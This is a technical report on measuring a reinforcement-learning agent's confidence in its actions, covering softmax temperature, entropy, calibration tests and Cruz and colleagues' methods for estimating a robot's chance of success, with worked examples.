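# Measuring a reinforcement-learning agent's confidence in an action, and how it changes during training

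## How an agent chooses an action, and what its confidence can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The agent observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Such agents play board games, steer robots and, when the agent is a language model, write code or operate software. Most agents compute numbers when choosing an action, and several of these look like a degree of confidence, such as the probability of choosing that action or the agent's estimate of the reward it will bring. In this report, a confidence readout is any number that someone computes from an agent and offers as its confidence in an action.

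A confidence readout is especially useful to someone supervising an agent that is still learning, because the agent's past behavior may be a poor guide to what it does after further updates. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that people hesitate to trust an agent that acts against their expectations without giving a reason, and that the same opacity makes it harder to use human guidance in training. A reliable readout would help the supervisor decide when to intervene and then judge whether the intervention changed anything.

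### States, rewards and Q-values

A state is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose an action, such as the position of the pieces on a board or a robot's location and battery level. An action is one of the moves available in that state. After each action, the environment (everything outside the agent) returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as a game or a delivery, which run from a starting state to a terminal one. The policy is the learned rule that gives each action a probability in each state, written π(a|s) for action a in state s.

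The agent tries to maximise the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a mild reason to reach the reward sooner. One can also read the discount as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

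The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of this discounted total if it takes the action now. The quantity that it estimates is

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting in s, taking a, and following the policy afterwards.

A Q-value depends on both the action and how the agent behaves afterwards. The true value of the same action can therefore rise during training as the agent gets better at the steps that follow.

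For example, a robot at a junction can take any of three corridors to its charging dock. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward. The discount is 0.9. Corridor A brings the reward after one discounted step, corridor B after two and corridor C after three, so their Q-values are 0.9, 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9³ = 0.729. The robot always reaches the dock, whichever corridor it takes.

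The robot does not start out with these values. It approaches them through learning updates, small corrections that it makes after each experience. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the step size η sets how far each correction goes. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, which combines the reward just received with the estimated value of the next state. Suppose that the robot's estimate for corridor A starts at 0, that η is 0.5, and that the robot has already learned that the state at the end of the corridor is worth 1. Entering A brings no immediate reward, so the fresh estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The first update moves Q from 0 to 0.45, the second to 0.675, the third to about 0.79, and so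 on towards 0.9.

Suppose the robot has gone down B and C many times but down A only twice. Its estimates for A, B and C are 0.675, 0.81 and 0.729, so A looks like the worst of the three even though it is the shortest. The figure 0.675 alone doesn't show whether the estimate is based on two trips or two thousand.

When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the Q-values, and an update after one experience also changes the estimates for other states. Many agents learn the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that earned more reward than usual. These agents often also learn a second function, the critic, which estimates value. The action probabilities and value estimates then come from different parts of the agent and may disagree.

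### From Q-values to a choice

The simplest rule is the greedy one: take the action with the highest Q-value. Its weakness shows in the half-trained robot, which would go down B every time and never discover that A is better. Agents therefore need some exploration, that is, some willingness to try actions that look inferior at present. The ε-greedy rule takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws one of all the actions at random. The softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, lets the probability of an action rise smoothly with its Q-value:

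π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T), with the sum over all actions b.

The temperature T controls how strongly differences in Q-value affect the action probabilities. As T approaches 0, the softmax approaches the greedy rule, and at high temperatures all actions become about equally likely. Once the Q-values have settled, the rules give these probabilities for the three corridors.

| Corridor | Q-value | Greedy | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 0.1 |
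|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100% | 93% | 36% | 63% |
| B | 0.81 | 0% | 3% | 33% | 26% |
| C | 0.729 | 0% | 3% | 31% | 11% |

The robot has learned the same thing in every column. If we read the probability of A as its confidence in A, that confidence would be anywhere from 36% to 100%, depending on the rule and setting the programmer picked.

The ε-greedy probabilities are the least informative. *Reinforcement Learning* compares ε-greedy and softmax on two actions, with ε = 0.1 and a softmax temperature of T = 1. Estimated rewards of 4.9 and 5.1 give ε-greedy probabilities of 5% and 95%, and so do estimates of 1 and 9. Softmax gives 45% and 55% for the first pair and practically 0% and 100% for the second. Softmax probabilities therefore reflect how far one action is ahead of another, at least while the temperature stays the same.

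The temperature often changes during training. *Extending a Quantum Reinforcement Learning Exploration Policy with Flags to Connect Four* (2025) describes an agent whose temperature follows a fixed formula, starting at 10.1 and falling towards 0.2 as the number of games grows. If the corridor robot followed that schedule with its Q-values already correct, the probability of A would rise from about 34% to about 48% without the robot learning anything. A rising action probability during training is therefore weak evidence of growing knowledge unless one knows how the temperature changed.

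### Three meanings of confidence

People use the word "confidence" for at least three properties of an agent, and measuring one but reporting another causes much confusion. The first is preference, or how strongly the policy favours one action over the others. The second is predicted success, or the estimated probability that the agent will complete the task if it takes the action. The third is how much experience that estimate is based on. When the agent has too little experience, the resulting doubt is called epistemic uncertainty, and more experience would reduce it.

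A train journey shows how these kinds of confidence can differ. A traveller reaches the station late, and only one train can still make her connection. Her preference for that train is almost total, yet she puts her chance of making the connection at about 30%. That estimate is more reliable if she has taken the line hundreds of times than if she is visiting a foreign country and mostly guessing. On another day, two trains leave a minute apart and both arrive in plenty of time, so she has almost no preference between them but is nearly sure to make her connection with either.

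Like the traveller with two good trains, the corridor robot will succeed whichever option it picks. Its chance of reaching the dock is 100% by every route, yet a softmax with T = 1 spreads its choices almost evenly. Its Q-value is 0.9 because discounting takes off a tenth for one step's delay, not because it has a 90% chance of success. Converting a Q-value into a success probability requires assumptions about the reward and the discount. If the discount factor is raised to 1, all three Q-values become 1 and the preference disappears, but the chance of success is still 100%. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the same effect in a small grid world, where without discounting every action has a value of 1 and the Q-values no longer show the shorter way to the goal.

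Epistemic uncertainty is distinct from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. According to *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2024), more experience or data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of an agent that plays arcade games. The agent's uncertainty about how a particular game works is epistemic, while its uncertainty about the random shape of the next piece in Tetris is aleatoric.

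Suppose that a corridor is sometimes blocked and that the robot initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If 7 of its first 10 trips succeed, Bayes' rule gives an estimated success rate of 67%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If 700 of 1,000 trips succeed, the estimate is 70% and the standard deviation is 1.4 points. The standard deviation is about nine times smaller, but the next trip still has only about a 70% chance of success. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates this with a biased coin. More flips give a more precise estimate of the bias, but each flip is as random as before.

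A count of past visits does not settle how far to trust an estimate. In *Introspective Agents*, Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016) describe a robot in a grid of nine cells that learns to predict the colours of the surrounding walls, one of which keeps changing. The robot has visited the corner next to that wall many times, but its prediction for the changing wall still deserves no trust because the error stays high. It can rely on its prediction for the steady wall in the same corner, which is based on as much experience but has a low error. This is a constructed illustration, not a measured result, but it supports their proposal to keep several confidence measures side by side. They add that the right response to low confidence depends on the setting, since it is an opportunity to learn in a safe environment but a reason to go carefully or not at all in a dangerous one.

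### Testing a readout against outcomes

Confidence is calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives an example from classification, where 80 of 100 predictions should be correct if each has a confidence of 0.8. For an agent, success means completing the task instead of predicting the correct label. If a readout gives each of 100 actions a 90% chance of success and 70 succeed, the readout is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

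To get one number for a whole set of actions, researchers sort the actions into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap in each bin, and average the gaps with larger bins counting for more. This is the expected calibration error, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes as a widely used measure:

ECE = Σ (number of actions in bin / total number) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|.

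If another 100 actions each have a stated 60% chance of success and 55 succeed, the gap for this group is 5 points. The expected calibration error over these and the 100 actions above is half of 20 plus half of 5, or 12.5 points.

The measured error depends on how the bins are chosen. Suppose a bin from 80% to 100% holds 50 actions with a stated chance of 85%, all of which succeed, and 50 with a stated chance of 95%, of which 40 succeed. Average confidence and success rate are both 90%, so the measured error is zero, although the stated chance is off by 15 points in each half. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) warns of this cancellation and reports that most confidence values of one common type of image network fell into only one or two of 15 bins. It used 100 bins to address the problem, but having fewer cases in each bin makes the success rates noisier.

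*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated, so poor calibration is not universal among neural networks. That finding may not apply to agents, though. An image classifier can be scored on every picture in a test set, but an agent produces outcomes only for the actions it takes, which are mostly the ones it already rates highly. An action's success rate also changes whenever the policy that chooses the later actions changes.

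The second common test, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only how well the readout ranks actions. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If successes are the positive cases, an AUROC of 1 means that every success scored higher than every failure, and 0.5 is chance level.

A readout can rank actions perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose that three of six actions succeed, with stated chances of 99%, 98% and 97%, and three fail, with stated chances of 96%, 95% and 94%. Every success ranks above every failure, so AUROC is 1. But the average stated chance is 96.5% and only half the actions succeeded, so the calibration error, using a single bin from 90% to 100%, is 46.5 points. AUROC depends only on the order of the stated chances, so any rescaling that keeps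 the order leaves it unchanged. Conversely, a readout that assigns 50% to all six actions has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't distinguish successes from failures.

Of the three meanings of confidence, only predicted success can be checked for calibration in the ordinary sense, because only it gives the probability of an outcome. A policy probability of 63% for corridor A is a forecast of how often the robot will enter A, and that forecast is correct by construction. Preference and epistemic uncertainty can still be scored by AUROC, which measures whether actions with a stronger preference, or with more experience behind them, succeed more often. That may be enough for a supervisor who can inspect ten actions out of a hundred and wants the ten most likely to fail. A rule that halts the agent whenever its predicted chance of success drops below 90% also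 needs calibration.

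## Reading preference from the action probabilities

Many agents sample their actions from a probability distribution, so a supervisor can use the probabilities as a confidence readout. This readout measures the agent's preference. Several methods can reduce the probabilities to one number, and they don't always agree.

The simplest measure of preference is the probability of the chosen action. The margin is the highest probability minus the second-highest. The action gap is the same subtraction done on Q-values. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the difference in value between the optimal action and the second best.

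Policy entropy uses the whole distribution:

H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), with the sum over all n actions.

The entropy of the action probabilities is 0 when one action has probability 1, and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n actions are equally likely. Dividing by ln n gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. One minus the normalised entropy is a readout we can call entropy confidence.

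The table gives the formulas, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest action probabilities in a state. The formula in the last row averages over a whole episode.

| Readout | Formula | Needs | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen action | p(a) | The policy's probability for that action | How the other actions share the rest |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | The two highest probabilities | All lower-ranked actions |
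| Action gap | Q₁ − Q₂ | The two highest Q-values | All lower-ranked actions, and the temperature |
| Entropy confidence | 1 − H(π)/ln n | Every action's probability | Which action the policy favours |
| Trajectory average | Mean of p(a) over the episode | The chosen action's probability at every step | Where in the episode the low values fell |

Suppose an agent has three actions, with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% in one state and 50%, 25% and 25% in another. The top probability is the same in both. The margin is 0 in the first state and 0.25 in the second, so by that measure the agent has a stronger preference in the second. Entropy confidence is higher in the first state (0.37) than in the second (0.05), because in the first the agent has ruled out one action.

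Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, use the trajectory average:

C(τ) = (1/L) Σ π(aₜ|sₜ), with the sum over the L steps of episode τ.

A later version of *REACT* searches for starting positions from which a trained agent shows varied and unexpected behavior, and it interprets a low average action probability as a sign that the policy has no clear preference between competing actions. The earlier version, by Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2024), looked for episodes with low averages because these may end in failure. However, in a grid world with holes, a search based on the average alone scored close to 0 on a measure of how widely the episodes' rewards varied. Random starting positions scored about 1.5, and a search that combined the average with two measures of how varied the routes were scored above 2.

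Any average can hide a single hesitant step in a long episode. If an agent takes 19 steps at 99% and one at 20%, the average is 95%, the same as for 20 steps at 95% each. A low value can also come from random sampling. An agent that gives an action a probability of only 3% will still take it occasionally, and the readout for that step is 3% even though the agent strongly preferred another action.

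### The effect of temperature

Under the softmax rule, the preference between two actions depends only on the difference between their Q-values and on the temperature. To see this, divide the probability of action a by the probability of action b. Both have the same sum in the denominator, so it cancels:

π(a|s) / π(b|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / exp(Q(s, b)/T) = exp([Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]/T).

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives the log-odds of the two actions:

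ln [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / T.

For the corridor robot, the Q-values of A and B are 0.9 and 0.81, a difference of 0.09. At T = 1 the log-odds are 0.09, so the robot enters A about 1.09 times as often as B. At T = 0.05 they are 1.8, and the robot enters A about six times as often.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Probability of B | 0.33 | 0.14 |
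| Probability of C | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Margin | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Entropy confidence | 0.002 | 0.52 |
| Action gap | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Entropy confidence rises from 0.002 to 0.52 although the Q-values are the same. One can at least hold the temperature constant when measuring confidence. *RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) in effect does this by applying a softmax with T = 1 to the raw Q-values. The level of measured confidence is still arbitrary, since there is no reason to consider 1 the right temperature.

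The units of reward matter in the same way. If the dock gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, the Q-values would be 9, 8.1 and 7.29. At T = 1 the robot would then choose A 63% of the time, exactly as it does at T = 0.1 with the original reward.

The action gap does not depend on the temperature, but it grows with the reward and depends on the learning rule. Bellemare and colleagues designed rules that widen the gap by lowering the Q-values of inferior actions without changing which action is best. They wanted a wider gap because, when the gap is small, a small error in the estimates can make the wrong action look best. In a simulation where an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, one of these rules led to policies that succeeded earlier in training. Because the learning rule affects the size of the gap, gaps from agents trained with different rules are not on the same scale.

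We can calculate the effect for a related rule, advantage learning. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) describes this rule as adding to each update the action's advantage (its Q-value minus the value of the state) multiplied by a constant. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for the others. With a constant of one half, the gap g between A and B settles where g = 0.09 + 0.5g, so it doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. The gap between A and C also doubles. A softmax on the new values therefore gives the same probabilities as halving the temperature on the original values.

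Some training methods also penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy, such as the one it started with. According to *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017), the softmax then multiplies each exponential by the action's probability under the reference policy. The log-odds of two actions become their log-odds under the reference policy plus their Q-value difference divided by T. If the reference policy chose B twice as often as A, the robot at T = 1 would enter B about 1.8 times as often as A, despite A's higher Q-value. Part of an agent's preference can therefore come from the reference policy, and the action probabilities alone don't show which part.

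### Indifference, doubt and knowledge

An even spread of probability may mean that the agent hasn't learned which action is best, or that it hardly matters which one it takes. Suppose that the corridor robot, at T = 0.05, gets a second command that also sends it down corridor A. Each of the two commands now has a probability of about 45%, and the robot enters corridor A 91% of the time instead of 83%. Yet the margin drops from 0.70 to 0, the action gap also drops to 0, and entropy confidence falls from 0.52 to 0.30, as if the robot had become less decided.

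*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) is about actions like these, which lead to the same next state. Baram and colleagues propose measuring the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action. In a deterministic world, this amounts to adding up the probabilities of all the actions with the same result before taking the logarithm, so the robot's two commands for A would count as one. To identify redundant actions, they train a model to estimate which action the agent took between two successive states. This corrects the readout for duplicate commands, but not for two equally good corridors, because they lead to different next states.

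In some problems the best policy is random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the optimal strategy is to pick each move at random with probability 1/3, which no opponent can exploit. An agent that has learned this strategy therefore has an entropy confidence of 0. Always playing rock would give it an entropy confidence of 1, but an opponent could then win every round by playing paper.

A peaked policy can also come from too little experience. The half-trained robot that had gone down A only twice had estimates of 0.675, 0.81 and 0.729 for the three corridors. At T = 0.05 it would choose B 79% of the time and A only 5% of the time. Its entropy confidence would be 0.42, not far below the fully trained robot's 0.52, even though it prefers the wrong corridor. None of the formulas includes the number of trips, so a preference based on a few trips can get the same confidence score as one based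 on many.

High entropy may still correlate with inexperience in a particular agent, and people do use it to flag unfamiliar situations. The definition of entropy doesn't guarantee that this works, so it has to be tested for each agent.

### Entropy bonuses

Designers often reward an agent for spreading probability across actions, because this encourages exploration and can make training more stable. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward plus α times the entropy of its policy. The best policy for this objective is again a softmax of the Q-values, with α as the temperature, but the Q-values now include expected future entropy bonuses.

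Soft actor-critic, a common method of this kind, can adjust α automatically. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) explains that a good value is hard to choose by hand because the entropy can vary unpredictably from task to task and during training as the policy improves. The method therefore sets a minimum for the average entropy and lets α change until the policy meets it. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the quantity that the method minimises:

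J(α) = average of −α [ln π(a|s) + H̄], where H̄ is the target entropy.

The average of −ln π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so J(α) equals α × (entropy − target). Minimising J raises α when the entropy is below the target, which makes the policy more even, and lowers α when the entropy is above it.

*Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) gives the usual entropy target for discrete actions as 98% of the maximum entropy. An agent that meets this target has an average entropy confidence of at most 0.02, however well it has learned the task. If the corridor robot's three Q-values stayed fixed, the robot would reach the target at a temperature of about 0.33, where the probability of A is 42%. If the dock's reward were ten times as large, the temperature would settle at about 3.3 and the probability of A would again be 42%.

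The entropy target applies to the average over many states, so the agent can strongly prefer one action in a few states if its action probabilities are close to uniform in the rest. A supervisor may still learn something from differences between states, but the overall level of entropy mostly reflects the target the programmer chose.

### Continuous actions

An agent that controls a robot arm or a car outputs one or more real numbers, such as a steering angle, instead of choosing from a list. Its policy is often a Gaussian, a bell curve whose mean μ is the action the agent favours and whose standard deviation σ is the width of the curve. The width is the natural measure of preference, because a narrow curve means that the agent keeps close to one action. But a Gaussian has only one peak. If a car could pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, a Gaussian policy could not give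 both sides a high probability without also putting a lot of probability on steering into the obstacle.

The height of the curve is a probability density, meaning probability per unit of action, and it can exceed 1. At the mean it equals 0.399/σ, so a steering policy with a standard deviation of 2 degrees has a density there of 0.20 per degree, or 11.4 per radian. Reading these densities as confidence would give 20% in degrees and 1,140% in radians. The trajectory average can have the same problem. Altmann and colleagues also applied their search to a simulated robot arm with continuous actions, where π(a|s) is a density unless it is first converted into something else.

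Entropy has a continuous version, differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral. For a one-dimensional Gaussian it equals ln(4.13σ). The steering policy has a differential entropy of 2.1 in degrees and −1.9 in radians. Since the value can be negative and changes with the unit, 0 doesn't mark certainty and there is no fixed maximum to divide by.

This also affects the entropy target. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* gives the usual target for continuous actions as minus the number of action dimensions, which is −1 for a single steering angle. A Gaussian policy exactly on this target has a standard deviation of 0.09 in whatever unit the programmer uses. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) shows that the rule can fail when an action may only range from −0.005 to 0.005. Even a uniform policy over this range has an entropy of −4.6 in natural logarithms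 (−2 in base 10), so the agent can never reach −1. The temperature then grows without limit and the policy moves towards uniform, regardless of what the agent has learned.

Using the probability of an interval avoids the problem with units. The steering policy has a 38% chance of choosing an angle within 1 degree of its mean, and this figure is the same in radians. With a standard deviation of half a degree, the chance would be 95%. The supervisor has to choose how wide an interval counts as the same action, ideally based on how much error the task allows.

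Even a confidence measure designed for continuous actions cannot separate indifference from doubt. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, measured confidence by dispersion instead of entropy and found a mean of −0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, for a simulated hopping robot that performed very well. Measured confidence was lowest when the robot was in mid-air, where moving the foot joint has little effect.

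### Comparisons that remain valid

Preference readouts are most useful for comparing states within one agent, at one temperature and with one set of actions. If the corridor robot gives its most probable action 83% at one junction and 40% at another with the same three options, its Q-values are further apart at the first junction. The supervisor can then check whether the options at the second junction really are similar or the robot has barely tried them.

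The condition about the set of actions matters even for normalised entropy. Suppose that T = 0.05 and someone closes corridor C, the robot's worst option. The probability of A rises from 83% to 86%, but entropy confidence falls from 0.52 to 0.41. It falls because part of the earlier score came from the low probability of C. Dividing by ln n, which is meant to make scores comparable across different numbers of actions, doesn't correct for this.

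A change of temperature is easier to correct for. With a plain softmax and no reference policy, multiplying the log-odds of two actions by the temperature gives the difference in their Q-values. A supervisor who has the Q-values can also recompute two checkpoints' probabilities at the same temperature. If the reward and the learning rule have stayed the same, any remaining difference comes from a change in the agent's estimates. The new estimates may still be worse, as they would be if the robot had one bad trip down A and began to favour B.

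## Estimating the chance that an action will succeed

An agent's strong preference for an action doesn't mean the action will work, so a supervisor also needs an estimate of its chance of success. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) proposed three ways for a robot to compute this while it learns: counting past successes, learning a separate table of success probabilities, and converting the Q-values. They wanted robots to explain their actions to people who know nothing about reinforcement learning, who would understand a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal more easily than a Q-value of −0.181.

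### Counting past successes

In the counting method, which Cruz and colleagues call memory-based, the robot keeps a list of the states and actions it passes through in an episode. Each time it takes an action in a state, it adds one to the number of tries for that pair. If the episode ends at the goal, the robot goes back through the list and adds one to the number of successes for every pair on it. The estimate is then

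P(s, a) = successes(s, a) / tries(s, a).

Cruz and colleagues use this method as the baseline for judging the other two because it comes directly from what the robot did. They estimate its memory use to be on the order of s × a × l × n, for s states, a actions per state, n episodes and an average episode length of l, so it keeps growing during training. That estimate seems too high, because their own pseudocode empties the list at the start of each episode and keeps only two counts per state and action, plus the current episode. The method also needs states that recur, and a robot that uses a camera almost never gets the same image twice.

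More seriously, the count lags behind the agent's learning. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 of its first 80 tries at an action, gets better at the steps that follow, and then succeeds in 19 of the next 20. The count gives an estimate of 39%, although the current success rate is about 95%. If the robot keeps succeeding 95% of the time, the estimate will take another 1,020 tries to reach 90%.

The lag is more dangerous when the agent gets worse. If an action has succeeded in 950 of 1,000 tries and a bad update then makes it fail 20 times in a row, the estimated chance of success is still 93%. Counting only the last 20 tries would fix this but make the estimate noisier, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points when the true rate is 95%. It also wouldn't help with an action the agent has stopped taking, because there are no recent tries to count.

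### Learning a table of success probabilities

The second method, which Cruz and colleagues call learning-based, gives the robot another table next to its Q-values. After each step the robot updates it by

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + η [ φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a) ],

where a′ is the action that the robot takes in the next state s′, and φ is a success flag, equal to 1 on the step that completes the task and 0 otherwise. The update looks like the one for Q-values, with two changes. The success flag replaces the reward, so bonuses and penalties that the programmer added to speed up learning don't affect the estimate. There is also no discount, so a success twenty steps away counts as much as a success on the next step. The table adds one number per state and action, a cost of order s × a that stays fixed during training. For camera images, a second neural network would have to replace the table.

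This method gives older tries less weight, which removes most of the lag. Cruz and colleagues set η to 0.3. For an action that ends the episode, the last 20 tries then carry more than 99.9% of the weight, so the 80 early tries in the example above would barely affect the estimate. However, the estimate also fluctuates more, and a single failure can lower it from nearly 100% to about 70%.

The table's estimates rise more slowly for actions further from the goal, because the effect of a success moves back only one step per visit. Take a robot that needs three moves to reach its goal, begins with a table of zeros, and succeeds in its first three episodes by the same route. After the first episode, only the last move has a value above zero (0.3). After the second, the middle move has 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and after the third, the opening move has 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027. The table therefore gives the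 opening move a 2.7% chance of success after it has succeeded three times out of three, while counting successes would give 100%. Neither figure is very reliable after three episodes, but a low value in this table can simply mean that the robot is new to the task.

The estimate also reflects the effect of the robot's exploration, since a′ is the action it actually takes. With exploration later switched off, the robot may succeed more often than the table predicts.

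### Converting Q-values into probabilities

The third method needs no extra memory. Cruz and colleagues call it introspection-based, and it starts from the assumption that the robot gets one reward R, at the end of the task. A Q-value is then roughly that reward after n steps of discounting:

Q(s, a) ≈ R × γⁿ, and so n ≈ log_γ (Q(s, a)/R).

This gives an estimated distance to the goal, in steps. To get from a distance to a probability, they divide n by 2 log_γ 10 and add 1. The division changes the base of the logarithm to 10, and the result is

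P = (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀ (Q/R) + 1),

clipped to between 0 and 1. The parameter σ stands for randomness in the environment. It is 0 if every action has its intended effect, and 0.1 if one action in ten may go astray.

Cruz and colleagues chose the ½ and the 1 to move the curve into a plausible range and make it fit the results of the other two methods. Neither constant follows from probability theory, and the formula still measures distance to the goal. In a corridor where nothing can go wrong, a faultless agent always reaches the goal, and the formula gives the following values with σ = 0.

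| Discounted steps to the reward | True chance of success | Reading, γ = 0.9 | Reading, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 77% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 54% | 96% |
| 44 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, each step towards the goal raises the estimated chance of success by 2.3 percentage points, and the estimate for an agent 44 steps away is 0%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate for the same agent would be 90%.

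A real risk of failure lowers the Q-value, but the logarithm shrinks its effect on the estimate. Suppose an action immediately succeeds or fails with equal probability, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its Q-value is 0.5, and the formula gives an 85% chance of success. This is higher than the 77% for the faultless agent ten steps from its goal, so a supervisor who started with the lowest estimates would check the wrong action first.

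Multiplying by 1 − σ counts failures twice if the robot learned its Q-values in an environment where actions can go astray, because those failures have already lowered the Q-values. It also caps every estimate at 1 − σ, even when the robot could easily recover from a failed action.

### The robot experiments

Cruz and colleagues compared the three methods in a simulated building with six rooms. The robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5, by either of two symmetric paths that take three moves each. In every room it can go left, go right or stay. Each of the four rooms along the way has an exit, and a robot that leaves through it fails the episode. The reward is 1 for reaching the table and -1 for leaving. The researchers trained 20 agents for 300 episodes each, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a softmax temperature of 0.25, and averaged the results.

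After 50 episodes, the chances of success from room 0, estimated by counting, were 48.09% for left, 70.46% for right and 64.24% for stay. By episode 300, all three were close to 90%. The two paths are mirror images, so the right-hand path's early lead must come from the robots' experience, not the building. When Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment with actions that went astray 10% of the time, left was ahead after 50 episodes, with 68.99% against 51.02% for right and 58.65% for stay. They attributed this to which path the robots happened to explore first.

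To compare the methods, they computed the mean squared difference between each method's estimates and the counted probabilities over training. As a control, they used the counted probabilities with 20% random noise added.

| Environment | Method | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action works | Success table | 0.0117 | 0.0110 | 0.0178 |
| Every action works | Conversion | 0.0095 | 0.0065 | 0.0083 |
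| Every action works | Noisy control | 0.0187 | 0.0245 | 0.0226 |
| 10% go astray | Success table | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0161 |
| 10% go astray | Conversion | 0.0058 | 0.0068 | 0.0045 |
| 10% go astray | Noisy control | 0.0271 | 0.0166 | 0.0218 |

The square roots of these values give typical differences of 10 to 13 percentage points for the success table and 7 to 10 points for the conversion. In one case, going right when actions can go astray, the success table was further from the count than the noisy control was.

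Room 1 is a harder test because going left there takes the robot out of the building. The robot has a 10% chance of going astray, so going left can avoid the exit, and thus succeed, at most 10% of the time. Counting gave this action a 4.76% chance of success, the success table 14.60% and the conversion 22.67%. For going right, the good action, the three gave 86.91%, 93.75% and 85.93%. All three methods ranked the actions correctly, but the success table and the conversion put the chance for going left above the 10% limit.

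In the other simulated task, a robot used camera images to sort six objects, moving each from a central table to one of two side tables. Cruz and colleagues trained 10 agents whose Q-values came from a neural network, and estimated probabilities only by converting those Q-values. After 300 episodes, the robot's first action, grabbing an object, had an estimated 59% probability of success, compared with 38% for moving left.

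The 59% probably doesn't measure the chance of sorting all six objects. The robot earns 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, a total of 3, so the assumption of a single final reward doesn't hold. If a flawless robot places one object every third step and finishes in the minimum of 18 steps, its Q-value at the start is about 1.12 with the discount factor of 0.9. Dividing by 3 and applying the formula gives only 79%, even though the robot performs perfectly. There is also no counted success rate to compare with the 59%.

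Finally, they rebuilt the six-room task with a physical robot and showed explanations to a user, as what they call a proof of concept. To explain its first move, the robot could give either a Q-value of 0.744 or a 95.8% probability of reaching the table. These figures don't quite match, because the formula turns 0.744 into 93.6%. They concluded that meaningful results would need more users with more varied backgrounds.

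Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) later ran a larger trial, reported in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, in which 228 people recruited online rated the usefulness of robots' explanations from 0 to 10. Each explanation used either a Q-value or a probability of success, assigned at random. Participants rated the probabilities higher, and with less variance. This supports predicted success as a way to communicate, but participants couldn't check whether the probabilities were right. One explanation replaced a Q-value of 0.621 with an 89.7% chance of reaching the table, which is exactly what the conversion gives. People may well prefer such a number because it sounds like a success rate, which is a reason to be careful when presenting numbers that aren't success rates.

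### What the agreement proves

Cruz and colleagues take the similarity of the three results as evidence that the methods that need fewer resources can replace counting. The curves correlate strongly, but they all start low and rise as the robot learns, and any two quantities that rise together over 300 episodes will be highly correlated. The conversion was also shaped to fit the other curves, so some of its agreement with them is built in. The noisy control, a copy of the right answer with random jitter added, is easy to beat on correlation because a smooth curve can follow the same trend and still be wrong about the level.

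The version where every action works gives a more specific reason for doubt. We can calculate that a fully trained robot using a softmax at a temperature of 0.25 should fail by taking an exit in only about one episode in a thousand, if its Q-values have settled. The true chance of success from room 0 is then close to 100% for every action, but all three methods' estimates end up near 90%.

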